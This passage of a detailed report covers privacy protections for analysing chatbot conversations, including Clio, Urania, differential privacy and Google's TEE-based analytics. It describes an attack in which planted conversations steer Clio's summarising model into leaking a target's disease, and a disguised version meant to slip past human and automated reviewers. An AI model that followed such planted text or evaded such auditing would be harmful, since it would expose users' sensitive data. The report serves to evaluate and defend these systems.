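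The attack works much less well when the data contains more conversations. In a further test, the attacker knew five of the target's symptoms, which alone were enough to guess half of the diseases. With Claude models, the attacker succeeded 63% of the time among 1,000 conversations, 54% among 10,000 and 52% among 100,000. In the largest sample, the planted conversations were grouped with the target's and revealed the disease for only two of the 100 patients. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

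### The automated auditor saw nothing wrong

The experiments above left out Clio's last privacy layer, the automated audit, which removes clusters rated 1 or 2 out of 5. Annamalai and colleagues tested this layer separately on 163 clusters from which their attacker had confidently read a disease. The auditor removed none of them and gave the top rating to more than half. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every model family made no difference.

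The auditor's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age, gender and common illnesses are general information. This is a reasonable reading of its instructions, because a description of a 42-year-old man with chest pains and asthma fits many people, and the auditor had no information about which of them the attacker was targeting. Anthropic's 2024 test, in which nearly all cluster descriptions scored 5, has the same weakness because it also used a model to judge whether the text identified anyone.

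A human reviewer might notice 49 nearly identical medical requests, so the researchers made a stealthier version of the attack. Its planted text made the cluster look like a request for a paper on the link between covid-19 and some disease. The attacker recognised the cluster by a number hidden in it and read off the disease. With Claude models, this worked for 64% of targets, compared with 63% for the undisguised version under the same conditions. The researchers did not test it on human reviewers, and 18% of the disguised descriptions still mentioned the patient's age or gender.

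They also attacked Urania, a system from Google researchers that offers differential privacy (DP), a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change the results. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and builds its descriptions from noisy keyword counts. A smaller value of a number called epsilon means a stronger bound. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's precision fell from 100% against Clio to 65% at an epsilon of 50, and to 48% at 25. At 48%, the attacker is wrong about half the time and learns little for certain. But with Qwen models and an epsilon of 50, precision was still 100%, and the paper calls both settings too weak for real use. Kairouz is also one of Urania's authors, so an independent repeat of this comparison would be useful.

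The paper argues that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are open to the same kind of attack, but does not test the attack on them. OpenAI's labels are fixed, so they can't repeat a user's secret, but an attacker could still fill a group with planted users. If a result must cover 100 users and the attacker controls 99 of them, the attacker can work out the last user's label from the published percentages.

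### CanaryBench and copied text

Testing whether a system repeats secrets word for word takes far less effort than a full attack. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted a "canary" in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. A canary is a unique string, such as an invented email address, that can only have come from one place. It then clustered the conversations, wrote summaries and searched the summaries for the exact strings.

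Mehta mainly tested summaries that quote example conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) leaked at least one. Only 2.8% of the canaries leaked, because each summary quoted few of the conversations in its cluster. Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a canary. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

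The finding of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the deletion rules included patterns for the canaries themselves. Mehta also applied both defences at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The high leak rate does not apply to Clio, where Claude writes a new description instead of quoting.

Builders can still run the method automatically after every software change and hold back a release if a canary appears. But it counts only exact copies, so it would miss a summary that revealed the colleague's asthma in different words, as well as all the disguised descriptions from the Clio attack.

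### The Imperial College audit

When Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations in spring 2026, it commissioned a test of its privacy protections on real data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company hopes to expand the programme and wanted to verify the protections first. It chose the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which mainly looks for weaknesses as an attacker would.

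Anthropic gave the lab the clusters it was about to publish, a written privacy threat model, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. A threat model sets out who might attack a system, with what means, and which outcomes count as harm. Anthropic's lists four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
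- learning such a fact about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organisation to an activity it has not made public

The attacker in this threat model is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, has the best AI models, and can use anything a member of the public could obtain. An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters little if it reveals that they like swimming, but much more if it reveals that they want to end a relationship.

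According to Anthropic, the auditors identified no user and found no violation of the threat model. However, they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not consider this a harm in itself, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise minimum cluster sizes substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording, and try the auditors' linking method on future releases.

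An earlier study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), examined interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released as individual transcripts, after telling participants that their words would not be attributed to them. Its sole researcher used a language model with web search to match the projects the scientists described to published papers. This often identified the paper, and sometimes the scientist. The Imperial team had comparable tools but identified nobody, which suggests that releasing clusters instead of transcripts does protect people from being identified by readers.

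However, the audit was short and covered results that Anthropic's staff had already read and partly redacted. Anthropic also does not report giving the auditors known targets to look for. If the auditors had received details of 50 volunteers whose conversations were in the data, they could have measured how many of the volunteers' details leaked. Without such targets, they could also have missed a leak because they would not have recognized it.

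Anthropic has also updated the threat model since the auditors used it. The current version cites the auditors' open-source finding as an example of something that is not a harm in itself. It doesn't show how the earlier version dealt with that point or with planted conversations.

### Could an attacker plant conversations in the real system?

Anthropic considered planted conversations and calls such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". The company announces the period a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the period or the researchers' question. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster above the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

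Annamalai and colleagues think attackers can overcome these obstacles. An attacker who expects sampling, or doesn't know the minimum size, can plant more copies, though this lowers the average success rate. Their disguised version is meant to get past reviewers, and their tests of the automated auditor give little reason to rely on it. They also argue that a leak of even a few people's data is a serious breach, because privacy should protect the worst-off user as well as the average one.

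Sampling seems to me the wrong place to leave this to intuition, since anyone can calculate its effect.

 

The operator in the earlier examples handles 10 million conversations a day, or 300 million a month. A study that samples 250,000 of a month's conversations includes one in 1,200, so an attacker would have to submit about 59,000 to get 49 into the sample on average. Exactly 49 would be sampled only about 6% of the time. If fewer were sampled, the cluster would stay below the minimum. If more were sampled, Clio would publish the cluster with or without the target, so its appearance would not show that the target was there.

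The attack also requires the target's own conversation to be in the sample, and planting more copies doesn't make that more likely. The researchers always included the target. If the attack works on 2% of sampled targets, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the chance of exposing one particular conversation in this study is about one in 60,000. Someone who discussed the same illness in 30 conversations would be at greater risk, and an operator that analysed all its traffic would lose the protection that sampling provides.

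Anthropic's judgement therefore looks right for an outsider pursuing one person. It is weaker for a malicious researcher. Anthropic considers that threat separately from an attacker who plants conversations, but a researcher who also planted conversations would know the question in advance and might know the approximate dates.

In the blog post *Research highlight*, Ted, a consultant who specialises in differential privacy (DP), accepts that Clio may not need DP in practice, because Anthropic samples conversations and does not share the data publicly. He objects to Anthropic presenting the design as private even without those conditions. The second condition no longer holds for the pilot, because Anthropic has published the exact results that the three groups received.

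An experiment on the real system could settle most of the factual dispute:

1. Several hundred volunteers each discuss an invented secret with Claude, and a third party keeps the list of secrets.
2. An outside team gets a few facts about each volunteer and plants conversations, without knowing the dates or the question.
3. Anthropic forces the volunteers' conversations into an otherwise normal sample, and its reviewers work as usual without knowing which clusters the team has targeted.
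4. The team names the secrets using only the published results, and the third party scores the answers.

Forcing the volunteers into the sample tests everything except sampling, whose effect is simple to calculate afterwards. If the team recovered no secrets from 300 volunteers, the true recovery rate would very likely be below 1%. A second round could imitate a dishonest researcher by giving the team the dates and the question. Only Anthropic can allow such a test. The two sides also disagree about how small a risk is acceptable, and the result wouldn't settle that.

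### Tests against outsiders say little about the operator

Both the attack and the audit concern people who read published results. Anthropic's threat model explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool, its general handling of user data and the security of its infrastructure. That scope is sensible for deciding whether to publish a set of clusters, but it leaves out most kinds of repurposing.

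Company insiders also face fewer obstacles to planting. An analyst may be allowed to see only clusters, but one who writes the facet question and chooses the sample knows everything an outsider would have to guess. By filtering for a rare topic, the analyst could also make a colleague's conversation much more likely to be included. Nobody has reported such an attack, but a test limited to outsiders would not show whether it could work.

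Management could use the safety version of Clio to find strike organisers without planting anything. The research version could still get a perfect score in every test described here, because a cluster about strikes that names nobody violates none of their criteria.

A test of internal reuse would have to start with someone who already has access. Auditors could set up dummy accounts, use them to discuss a strike, and have a manager instruct an authorised employee to find them. They would record who could refuse and what evidence the search left. If the employee failed to find the accounts, the auditors would know that the controls had worked during the test, but management could still change the permissions later.

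## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and against whom

Differential privacy (DP) provably limits how much any one record can influence a result. This guarantee holds against every reader of the result, whatever they already know and however much computing power they have. By contrast, a failed attack on published summaries shows only that one attacker failed. DP does not cover the conversations behind the result, which the operator usually keeps.

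### The definition

A mechanism is a procedure that takes a dataset, uses some randomness and produces a result. Two datasets *x* and *x′* are neighbours if they are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A mechanism *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for all neighbours *x* and *x′* and every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ for rare failures. The constant e is about 2.72, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could influence the result, so the result would contain no information about the data.

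### A noisy count

Suppose an operator wants to publish how many conversations last week mentioned a strike. The true count is 120, and each conversation came from a different person. Before publishing the count, the operator adds random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1, which has density ½ · e^(−|z|). The noise is usually small and exceeds 3 in either direction only 5% of the time.

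Suppose the published figure is 121.3. A manager already knows of 119 conversations and suspects that a particular employee had one more. The noise was 1.3 if she did and 2.3 if she didn't. The first explanation is more likely by a factor of e^(−1.3) / e^(−2.3) = e, or about 2.72, and no published figure could make one explanation more likely than the other by a larger factor. A manager who was 50% sure beforehand can be at most 73% sure afterwards, and a suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%.

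For Laplace noise, ε is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by the scale of the noise. Here that is 1/1 = 1. If one person could add five conversations, the same noise would give an ε of 5 and a factor of 148. To restore an ε of 1, the operator would need noise of scale 5, which shifts the count by at most 15 in 95% of cases. Operators therefore often cap how many records each person can contribute and ignore the rest.

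Under basic composition, privacy budgets add up over releases. If the operator publishes such a count every day for 30 days, and the same people can appear in all of them, the total ε is 30. The factor is then more than ten trillion, which is no protection in practice. If the operator counted the same conversations every day with fresh noise, the manager could average the 30 figures and tell 119 from 120 about 97% of the time. Keeping the total at 1 would require noise of scale 30 each day. An error of up to 90 would make a count of 120 useless but would hardly matter in a count of 120,000.

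If the guarantee covers conversations instead of people, and each conversation is counted on only one day, it affects at most one release and ε stays at 1. But the total ε for someone who talks about the strike every day is still 30.

### How Urania writes summaries

Anthropic considered DP hard to apply to Clio because Clio's summaries are free text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, got round this by reducing each conversation to a few words from a fixed list before writing any summary. Their system, built at Google Research, works like this:

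1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding.
2. A DP version of k-means finds cluster centres, with enough noise that no single conversation can influence them much. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre.
3. The system counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200.
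5. The system counts how often each keyword occurs in the cluster, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
6. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 each use part of the budget, so the total is

ε = ε_clusters + ε_sizes + ε_keywords

One conversation can change five keyword counts by one each, so the keyword noise needs a scale of 5/ε_keywords, just as it did for the person with five conversations. The last step adds no privacy loss, because a calculation on a DP result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This property is called post-processing.

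The keyword list could itself reveal information about the private conversations. Liu and colleagues tried lists from public chats and lists from the private conversations. The second kind needs its own share of the privacy budget. A word from the private conversations becomes a candidate only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. With an ε of 1, a δ of one in a million and five words per conversation, their formula gives a threshold of 66. A word that occurs in just one conversation can pass only if the noise takes its highest possible value. The chance of this for any of a conversation's five words is about one in a million, which δ allows. If it does happen, the unique word enters the process however small ε is.

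### Why the language model can misbehave

The model that writes Urania's summaries never sees a conversation, so the planted instructions that worked against Clio cannot reach it. The model that picks the keywords does read conversations and might follow them, but at worst it would choose the wrong five words, and the noise is large enough to cover any choice of five. The privacy proof therefore holds even if an attacker takes over the keyword model or Google replaces it with a worse one. Clio's first privacy layer, by contrast, depends on Claude following its instructions.

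Urania depends on ordinary code instead. Its prompt limits the model to five keywords from the list, but the model may not comply, so the software has to discard any keywords after the fifth and any that aren't on the list. The system must also process each conversation separately, because otherwise one person's chat could change the keywords for many others.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) claims that the guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data. This is too strong, because the guarantee weakens as ε increases. Annamalai and colleagues still extracted diseases from Urania at an ε of 50, although their copy used a keyword list containing every disease in the test and summarised clusters of any size. Leaving disease names off the list would have made the attack much harder.

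Whoever writes the list also decides what the summaries can cover. An operator that added "strike", "union" and "walkout" would get much clearer reports on labour disputes without changing ε.

### What Urania's tests found

Clio's code is not public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version without DP for comparison. They ran both systems on conversations from LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. They then measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The totals below include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list:

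| Paper's name for the setting | ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | no limit | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows a factor of 148, and at that setting Urania had already lost most of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest DP setting to about 300 at the strongest. The paper attributes much of this loss to the private clustering, which places many centres far from any conversation. It does not establish which topics disappear first, which matters to anyone who wants to use the system to look for unusual misuse.

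Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the summaries are good, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated their summaries separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses of detail more often.

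Knop and Liu also tested privacy in 200 runs on 100 invented conversations. In half of the runs, one conversation was about a sensitive medical subject, and an attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether it was included. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection, but with 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The test also used an ε of 21, at which the formal limit is a factor of about 1.3 billion, so the guarantee does little to explain the attacker's failure. The better argument for Urania is its proof of privacy at a much smaller ε.

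*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Google researchers, proposes a replacement for the clustering. A language model first extracts keywords from each conversation, and a DP step keeps only the common ones. A model then proposes topics from those keywords and sorts the conversations into them. The system repeats this to find subtopics, and the privacy budgets for the levels add up. In the paper's tests, Urania deteriorated rapidly as ε became small, while CALLIOPE's topics mostly became less specific.

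In the extreme case, no keyword survives the noise and the model generates topics from its general knowledge. The resulting list can look plausible yet contain no information about the users. Readers should check the noisy size of each topic before concluding that people discuss it.

### One conversation or one person

Google has applied Urania to real Gemini conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied image creation and editing without looking at any image or individual prompt. They sorted 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 into about 800 clusters, from restaurant logos to portraits in the style of Rembrandt. The total ε for everything they published was at most 0.04, with a δ of zero.

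That is far below the settings in Urania's original tests. Random sampling probably explains much of the difference. Each conversation entered the study by chance, and one that the study leaves out cannot influence the result. If an operator samples a fraction *q* of all conversations and analyses them with a budget of ε, the budget for the full collection is

ε_total = ln(1 + q · (e^ε − 1))

If one conversation in 500 is sampled and ε is 3, for example, the effective ε is just under 0.04. This smaller figure applies only against readers who don't know which conversations are in the sample, so it doesn't apply against anyone at the operator who can see the sample.

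The guarantees in Urania and the image study each cover a single conversation. The ε values add up across a person's conversations, so a user with 30 conversations in the image study's source data has a total ε of 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, which is still reasonable protection. At an ε of 1 per conversation, the same user's total would be 30, which offers no useful protection.

| ε | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
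|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (image study, one conversation) | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 1.2 (image study, 30 conversations) | 3.3 | 3.2% |
| 5 (Urania's "high privacy") | 148 | 60% |
| 21 (Urania's privacy test) | 1.3 billion | almost 100% |

The last two rows leave out δ and count only one conversation.

Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem for Urania. Cohen and colleagues allow the protected unit in CALLIOPE to be either a conversation or a person. Slides from a Google talk, published by USENIX, give a per-user ε of 1 for discovering labels in a related system that analyses transcripts. A drawback of protecting a whole person in a central system is that account identifiers have to stay attached to the text during the analysis, so that the software can group conversations by account and cap each person's influence.

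### Who sees the raw data

Urania follows the central model of differential privacy, in which the operator collects readable conversations and adds noise only to the results. In the local model, each phone or laptop adds noise before it sends anything, so the operator never receives the true answer. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that this protects people who don't trust the operator but makes the totals less accurate.

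Local DP is much less accurate than the central model. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, 120 of whom have discussed a strike, and each phone reports yes or no to whether its user has done so. For an ε of 1, each phone sends the true answer with a probability of e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. The operator expects about 2,745 yes answers, nearly all of them false. It can correct for the known error rate, but the estimate still has a 95% margin of error of about 190 users, compared with 3 in the central model. Local DP therefore works best for measuring common behaviour among millions of people.

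The shuffle model puts a separate server, the shuffler, between the phones and the operator. The shuffler removes the senders' identities and mixes the reports before passing them on. Because the operator can't tell whose report is whose, each phone can add less noise for the same overall guarantee. If the shuffler secretly shares the senders' identities, users are protected only weakly, by the noise their own phones added.

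| | Central | Local | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw data? | The operator | Only the user's device | Only the user's device |
| What does the operator receive? | Everything | A noisy answer from each user | Noisy answers without senders |
| Whom must users trust? | The operator | Whoever ships the software | Whoever ships the software, and the shuffler |
| Accuracy | High | Low | In between, and better with more users |

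Apple collects noisy signals from phones to learn which prompts people use for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Apple says it sees only commonly used prompts and cannot connect a signal to a device. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) adds that only users who agreed to share device analytics take part.

Noisy reports of this kind are hard to repurpose once collected. For example, an operator cannot search answers about emoji for mentions of strikes. But as with any classifier on the device, whoever writes the software can use an update to make the phones answer a new question.

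Local DP also can't hide a prompt from a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, so DP for such chatbots usually means the central model, which leaves the archive as readable as before. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the risks of collecting data centrally.

*Models Matter*, a study of how to explain differential privacy (DP) to the public, finds that existing explanations create inaccurate expectations because the protection depends on which model of DP is in use. An operator that advertises DP should therefore state who holds the raw data, as well as the ε, the unit and the period it covers. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a reference for checking such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

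### Facts about groups stay visible

Differential privacy (DP) is designed to let readers learn about groups. A study that links smoking to cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would do so whether or not she took part. DP limits only the harm that comes from having her record in the data.

Differential privacy leaves ample room for repurposing. Suppose an operator publishes noisy counts of conversations about protests in two towns of similar size, with an ε of 1 per person. The true counts are 120 and 40, and the noise rarely exceeds 3. Police who read the report can tell which town to send officers to, though they can't tell whether any particular resident asked about protests. The gap between the towns is 80 people, and for a group of that size the formal limit grows to e⁸⁰, which is too large to offer any meaningful protection. If police set up a roadblock in the first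 town, it could also affect residents who never used the chatbot.

The image study contains a harmless version of this. Tucker-Ray and colleagues published rankings of countries by image-editing habits within their total ε of 0.04. In Bangladesh, 35.2% of conversations in the sample involved changes to clothing, more than in any other country, and in India 65.5% referred to people. An analyst could produce a similar ranking about protests with the same ε.

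Noise helps protect small groups. If only four people in a village asked about a protest, an error of up to 3 would make the reported count nearly useless. An operator worried about larger groups would have to restrict which questions or places it reports on. Differential privacy has no setting for that, because its formula is the same for questions about clothing and questions about protests.

### What the operator can still do

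In the central model, management can ignore the mechanism and search the archive directly, or keep the mechanism and raise ε. At an ε of 50, the noise in the strike count would have a scale of 0.02, and rounding to the nearest whole number would remove it. A reader who sees "120" in a report can't tell how much noise the operator added, if any. To prove the amount to outsiders, the operator needs evidence of which software ran. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes Google's attempt to get that evidence from protected hardware.

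Besides the archive, an operator that wanted to find the strike's organisers could use Urania's cluster assignments. Urania has to assign every conversation to a cluster to count keywords, so the system holds a list of the conversations in a strike cluster while it runs. The operator could save this list and look up the accounts. Liu and colleagues used a similar mapping to evaluate their summaries, and state that it violates DP and that they never release it.

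Differential privacy can restrain an analyst who receives only noisy results and cannot change ε, reset the total privacy budget or open the logs. Even with bad intentions, such an analyst couldn't use Urania to investigate a colleague. But this protection depends on someone else controlling the settings and the logs, and inside a company that person reports to management.

### No list of suspects

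A reader who has only differentially private results cannot turn them into a reliable list of people. An employer that obtained a year of published statistics, or a government that demanded them, would still not know who had discussed a strike, as long as the total privacy loss (ε) per person stayed small. This technical safeguard also covers reuse that nobody foresaw at publication. To get names, the operator would have to go back to the conversations, if it still has them.

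The same property makes DP unsuitable for finding one dangerous user. Suppose a safety team built an alarm from DP results alone, with an ε of 1 per person and a δ of zero. Let *E* in the definition be the event that the alarm flags a particular user. If the alarm would flag her 1% of the time without her data, it can flag her at most 2.7% of the time with it, even if she asked for help with a weapon. In a service with a million users, such an alarm could flag about 10,000 innocent people and still miss at least 97% of the dangerous ones. A better algorithm cannot improve on this, because the limit follows from the guarantee.

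A provider therefore still needs classifiers linked to accounts to stop individual attackers, and applying differential privacy to its research statistics does not prevent anyone from repurposing those classifiers.

DP results can still help with large-scale abuse, because a group like the spam network Anthropic found with Clio could be big enough to appear in DP clusters too. The safety team would learn roughly how many conversations were involved and what they were about, but not which accounts produced them. To ban the accounts, the team would have to go outside the DP system and open the underlying records.

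## Processing in protected hardware that outsiders can check

An operator can promise to add noise to its statistics or discard text after reading it, but outsiders normally can't see which software its servers run. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the code running there, so a phone can check that code before sending any data.

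### How remote attestation works

The administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory and stops the rest of the machine from reading it, including the hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one server. The program inside the TEE still works on readable text.

The signed statement is a remote attestation. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, explain how Meta uses it to collect statistics from phones:

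1. Meta makes the program's code available for audit, along with a hash of the finished program.
2. The TEE produces a signed statement containing the hash of the program it has loaded, the hash of its starting settings, and its half of a key exchange.
3. The phone checks the signature, compares the hash with the published one, and checks the settings. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. Otherwise the phone completes the key exchange and encrypts its data so that only that program can read it.

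Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. To establish that, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the published hash. More code takes longer to check, so Meta's TEE program only adds up reports, drops small groups and adds noise. Google, by contrast, runs a whole language model inside its TEEs.

### Google's system for insights into AI use

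Google built its system to learn how people use AI features without seeing their data. It runs in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones, whose developers wanted to know whether people record reminders, notes to self or business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, and the technical paper *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* describe these steps:

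1. The phone selects a transcript, but only if the user has switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone".
2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in a TEE, and an access policy. The policy names the programs that may process the data, in order, with limits such as ε (the strength of the privacy guarantee) and the number of uses. The phone checks that a public tamper-evident log lists both the policy and the key service's software.
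3. The phone encrypts the transcript, binds the policy to it and uploads both.
4. A processing program in another TEE asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service compares the program's attestation with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
5. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, such as what the topic is. The software resets the model after every upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
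6. A final program adds up the answers, limits how much any upload can contribute, and adds noise. Only these totals leave the TEEs unencrypted.

The phone has to verify only the key service, which then verifies all the other programs, so Google can process a transcript long after the phone has gone offline.

Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* describes someone who dictates a reminder to call an insurer that includes a policy number, a phone number and a home address. The model reduces this to the category "reminder". The results include a category only if enough people's recordings fall under it, so a rare one such as "alien encounter" is left out.

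The key service also stores the record of which uploads a program has already used. If Google restarted the service to erase that record, perhaps to repeat an analysis and average out the noise, it would destroy the decryption keys too.

The keys have expiry dates, but the key service relies on a clock that Google controls. Google could stop the clock to keep old keys valid, though phones would soon stop uploading because every new key would look expired. The paper therefore describes its time limit on data as "best-effort" and not verifiable. Even a key kept past its expiry date would open the data only to the programs in the policy.

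### The scale and the epsilon values

Recorder's system runs Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on AMD processors without graphics chips. According to Tandon, it handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. The operator in the earlier examples, with 10 million conversations a day, would need about 100 batches to process each day's conversations. Speed and memory limit the use of larger models, especially those with more than 20 billion parameters, so Google plans to add Nvidia graphics chips or its own AI chips (TPUs).

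Using TPUs would weaken one of the design's assumptions. The technical paper assumes that the maker of the TEE hardware is independent of the company running the analysis and does not collude with it. That is plausible when AMD makes the hardware and Google runs the analysis, but if Google also made the chip, users would have to rely on Google's own claims about what the chip does.

Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user for the published Recorder results. However, according to the paper, the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both can be true if each phone uploads once in the period covered. A phone that uploaded every day for a week would have a total ε of 7. Google plans to let the policy define the unit, for example as one user's data for one week, so that the guarantee no longer depends on the upload schedule.

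An earlier version looks for new words in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports an ε of ln(3), about 1.1, per device per week. The previous method used local differential privacy and gave an ε of 10 per day against a server that looked at individual reports. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. If a phone takes part every week, the weekly values add up to about 57 over a year, so the guarantee is weak for a word that the phone's owner types all year.

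### A new question about old data

The access policy fixes the programs and the noise but not the model's prompt, because the mathematical guarantee holds for any prompt. Google supplies the prompt while the system is running. According to Lagzdin and Ramage, developers can change it frequently, and even a prompt designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that person.

Their claim that the system works "without the risk of data being used for any other purpose" is too strong. A developer could ask which recordings mention a strike, and Google would receive a noisy count of something no user had expected it to measure, with no change in the public log.

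The policy does prevent other kinds of reuse. If it allows each upload to be used in only one result, a transcript that Google has already counted by topic can't be counted again for mentions of strikes. Google also can't run a program that lists the people who mentioned a strike, because the key service wouldn't give it a key.

For this to work, the noise also has to protect a user whose upload Google surrounds with fake ones. In the technical paper's example, Alice's upload belongs either to a category called "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". To decide how much noise to add, the system estimates how many categories a typical upload has, using the 83rd percentile. A dishonest operator adds 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd, so the percentile is 1 if her upload is only "normal" and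 2 if it is also "embarrassing". Google's system therefore adds noise to this estimate as well as to the final totals.

The lengths of encrypted files, a program's running time and its pattern of memory use can all reveal something about the data. According to the paper, the system does not yet protect against these leaks, known as side channels.

### Who can change the policy

Google can change the policy for future uploads without outside approval. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google signs each policy and program and records the signature in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit. Phones can require a second signature, for example from an outside auditor, but Google's production system did not use this option as of the paper's March 2025 revision.

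Google could therefore sign a policy that released every new transcript in readable form. Phones would accept it once it was signed and logged. The log entry would be public, but someone would have to monitor Rekor for Google's signatures to notice it, then find the source code behind each new entry, rebuild the program and work out what it does. The signed statements should help with this. Transparency.dev describes a proposal in which each statement expires after a set time and makes claims about the program that outsiders could disprove.

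One competent watcher can protect every user, and Google can't show that watcher a harmless policy while sending a different one to a particular group of phones. But nobody is required to watch, and users would see no notice on their phones.

Google also writes the app that controls what gets uploaded. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer the same proof for software on the phone, because few phones have suitable TEEs and the apps may be proprietary. A modified version of Recorder could skip the key service and send transcripts to an ordinary server without leaving a trace in Rekor.

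For someone at Google who wanted to find strike organisers among Recorder's users, the possibilities are:

| Reuse | Who can do it alone | Who outside Google would see it | Does it reach old transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count recordings that mention a strike | Staff who can change the prompt | Nobody | Yes, those with uses left, but only as noisy totals |
| List the people who made them | Nobody, while the TEEs are secure | Nobody needs to, because it fails | No |
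| Sign a new policy that releases transcripts | Whoever controls Google's signing key | Anyone who watches the log and reads the code | No |
| Change the app to send transcripts elsewhere | Whoever ships the app | Researchers who take the update apart | Yes, those still on the phone |

### Adding cryptography to the hardware

The list of people stays inaccessible only while the TEEs are secure. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more side channels, noting that they regularly discover new ones and citing two recent examples, SNPeek and TDXray. Google's zero-trust aggregation, announced in May 2026, is designed to protect individual reports even if a TEE fails. Google uses it to measure how well SafetyCore's classifiers work on Android phones.

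The central idea is to use encryption that still works when a server adds the encrypted numbers together. In a toy version, three phones report 1, 0 and 1, and each adds a secret key to its report before sending it:

| Phone | Report | Key | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| B | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 2 | 67 | 69 |

If the server learns only that the keys add up to 67, it can subtract this from 69 to get the correct total of 2, but it can't work out any single report. Google's real protocol uses a more complex, lattice-based form of encryption. Small committees of other phones hold pieces of information that help unlock the total, with noise added. Each phone submits its report in a single message, whereas earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds.

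Users no longer have to trust the TEE to keep individual reports secret, because no server ever decrypts one. They must instead trust that Google doesn't control enough of the committee phones to decrypt an individual report, and they still depend on whoever supplies the software on their own phone. The TEE still provides evidence that Google is running the published protocol.

The method computes totals. A language model can't read an encrypted transcript, so Recorder would have to sort its transcripts on the phone to use this protection. Gascón and Raykova say they are looking for ways to support more kinds of calculation.

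### Answering AI requests inside protected hardware

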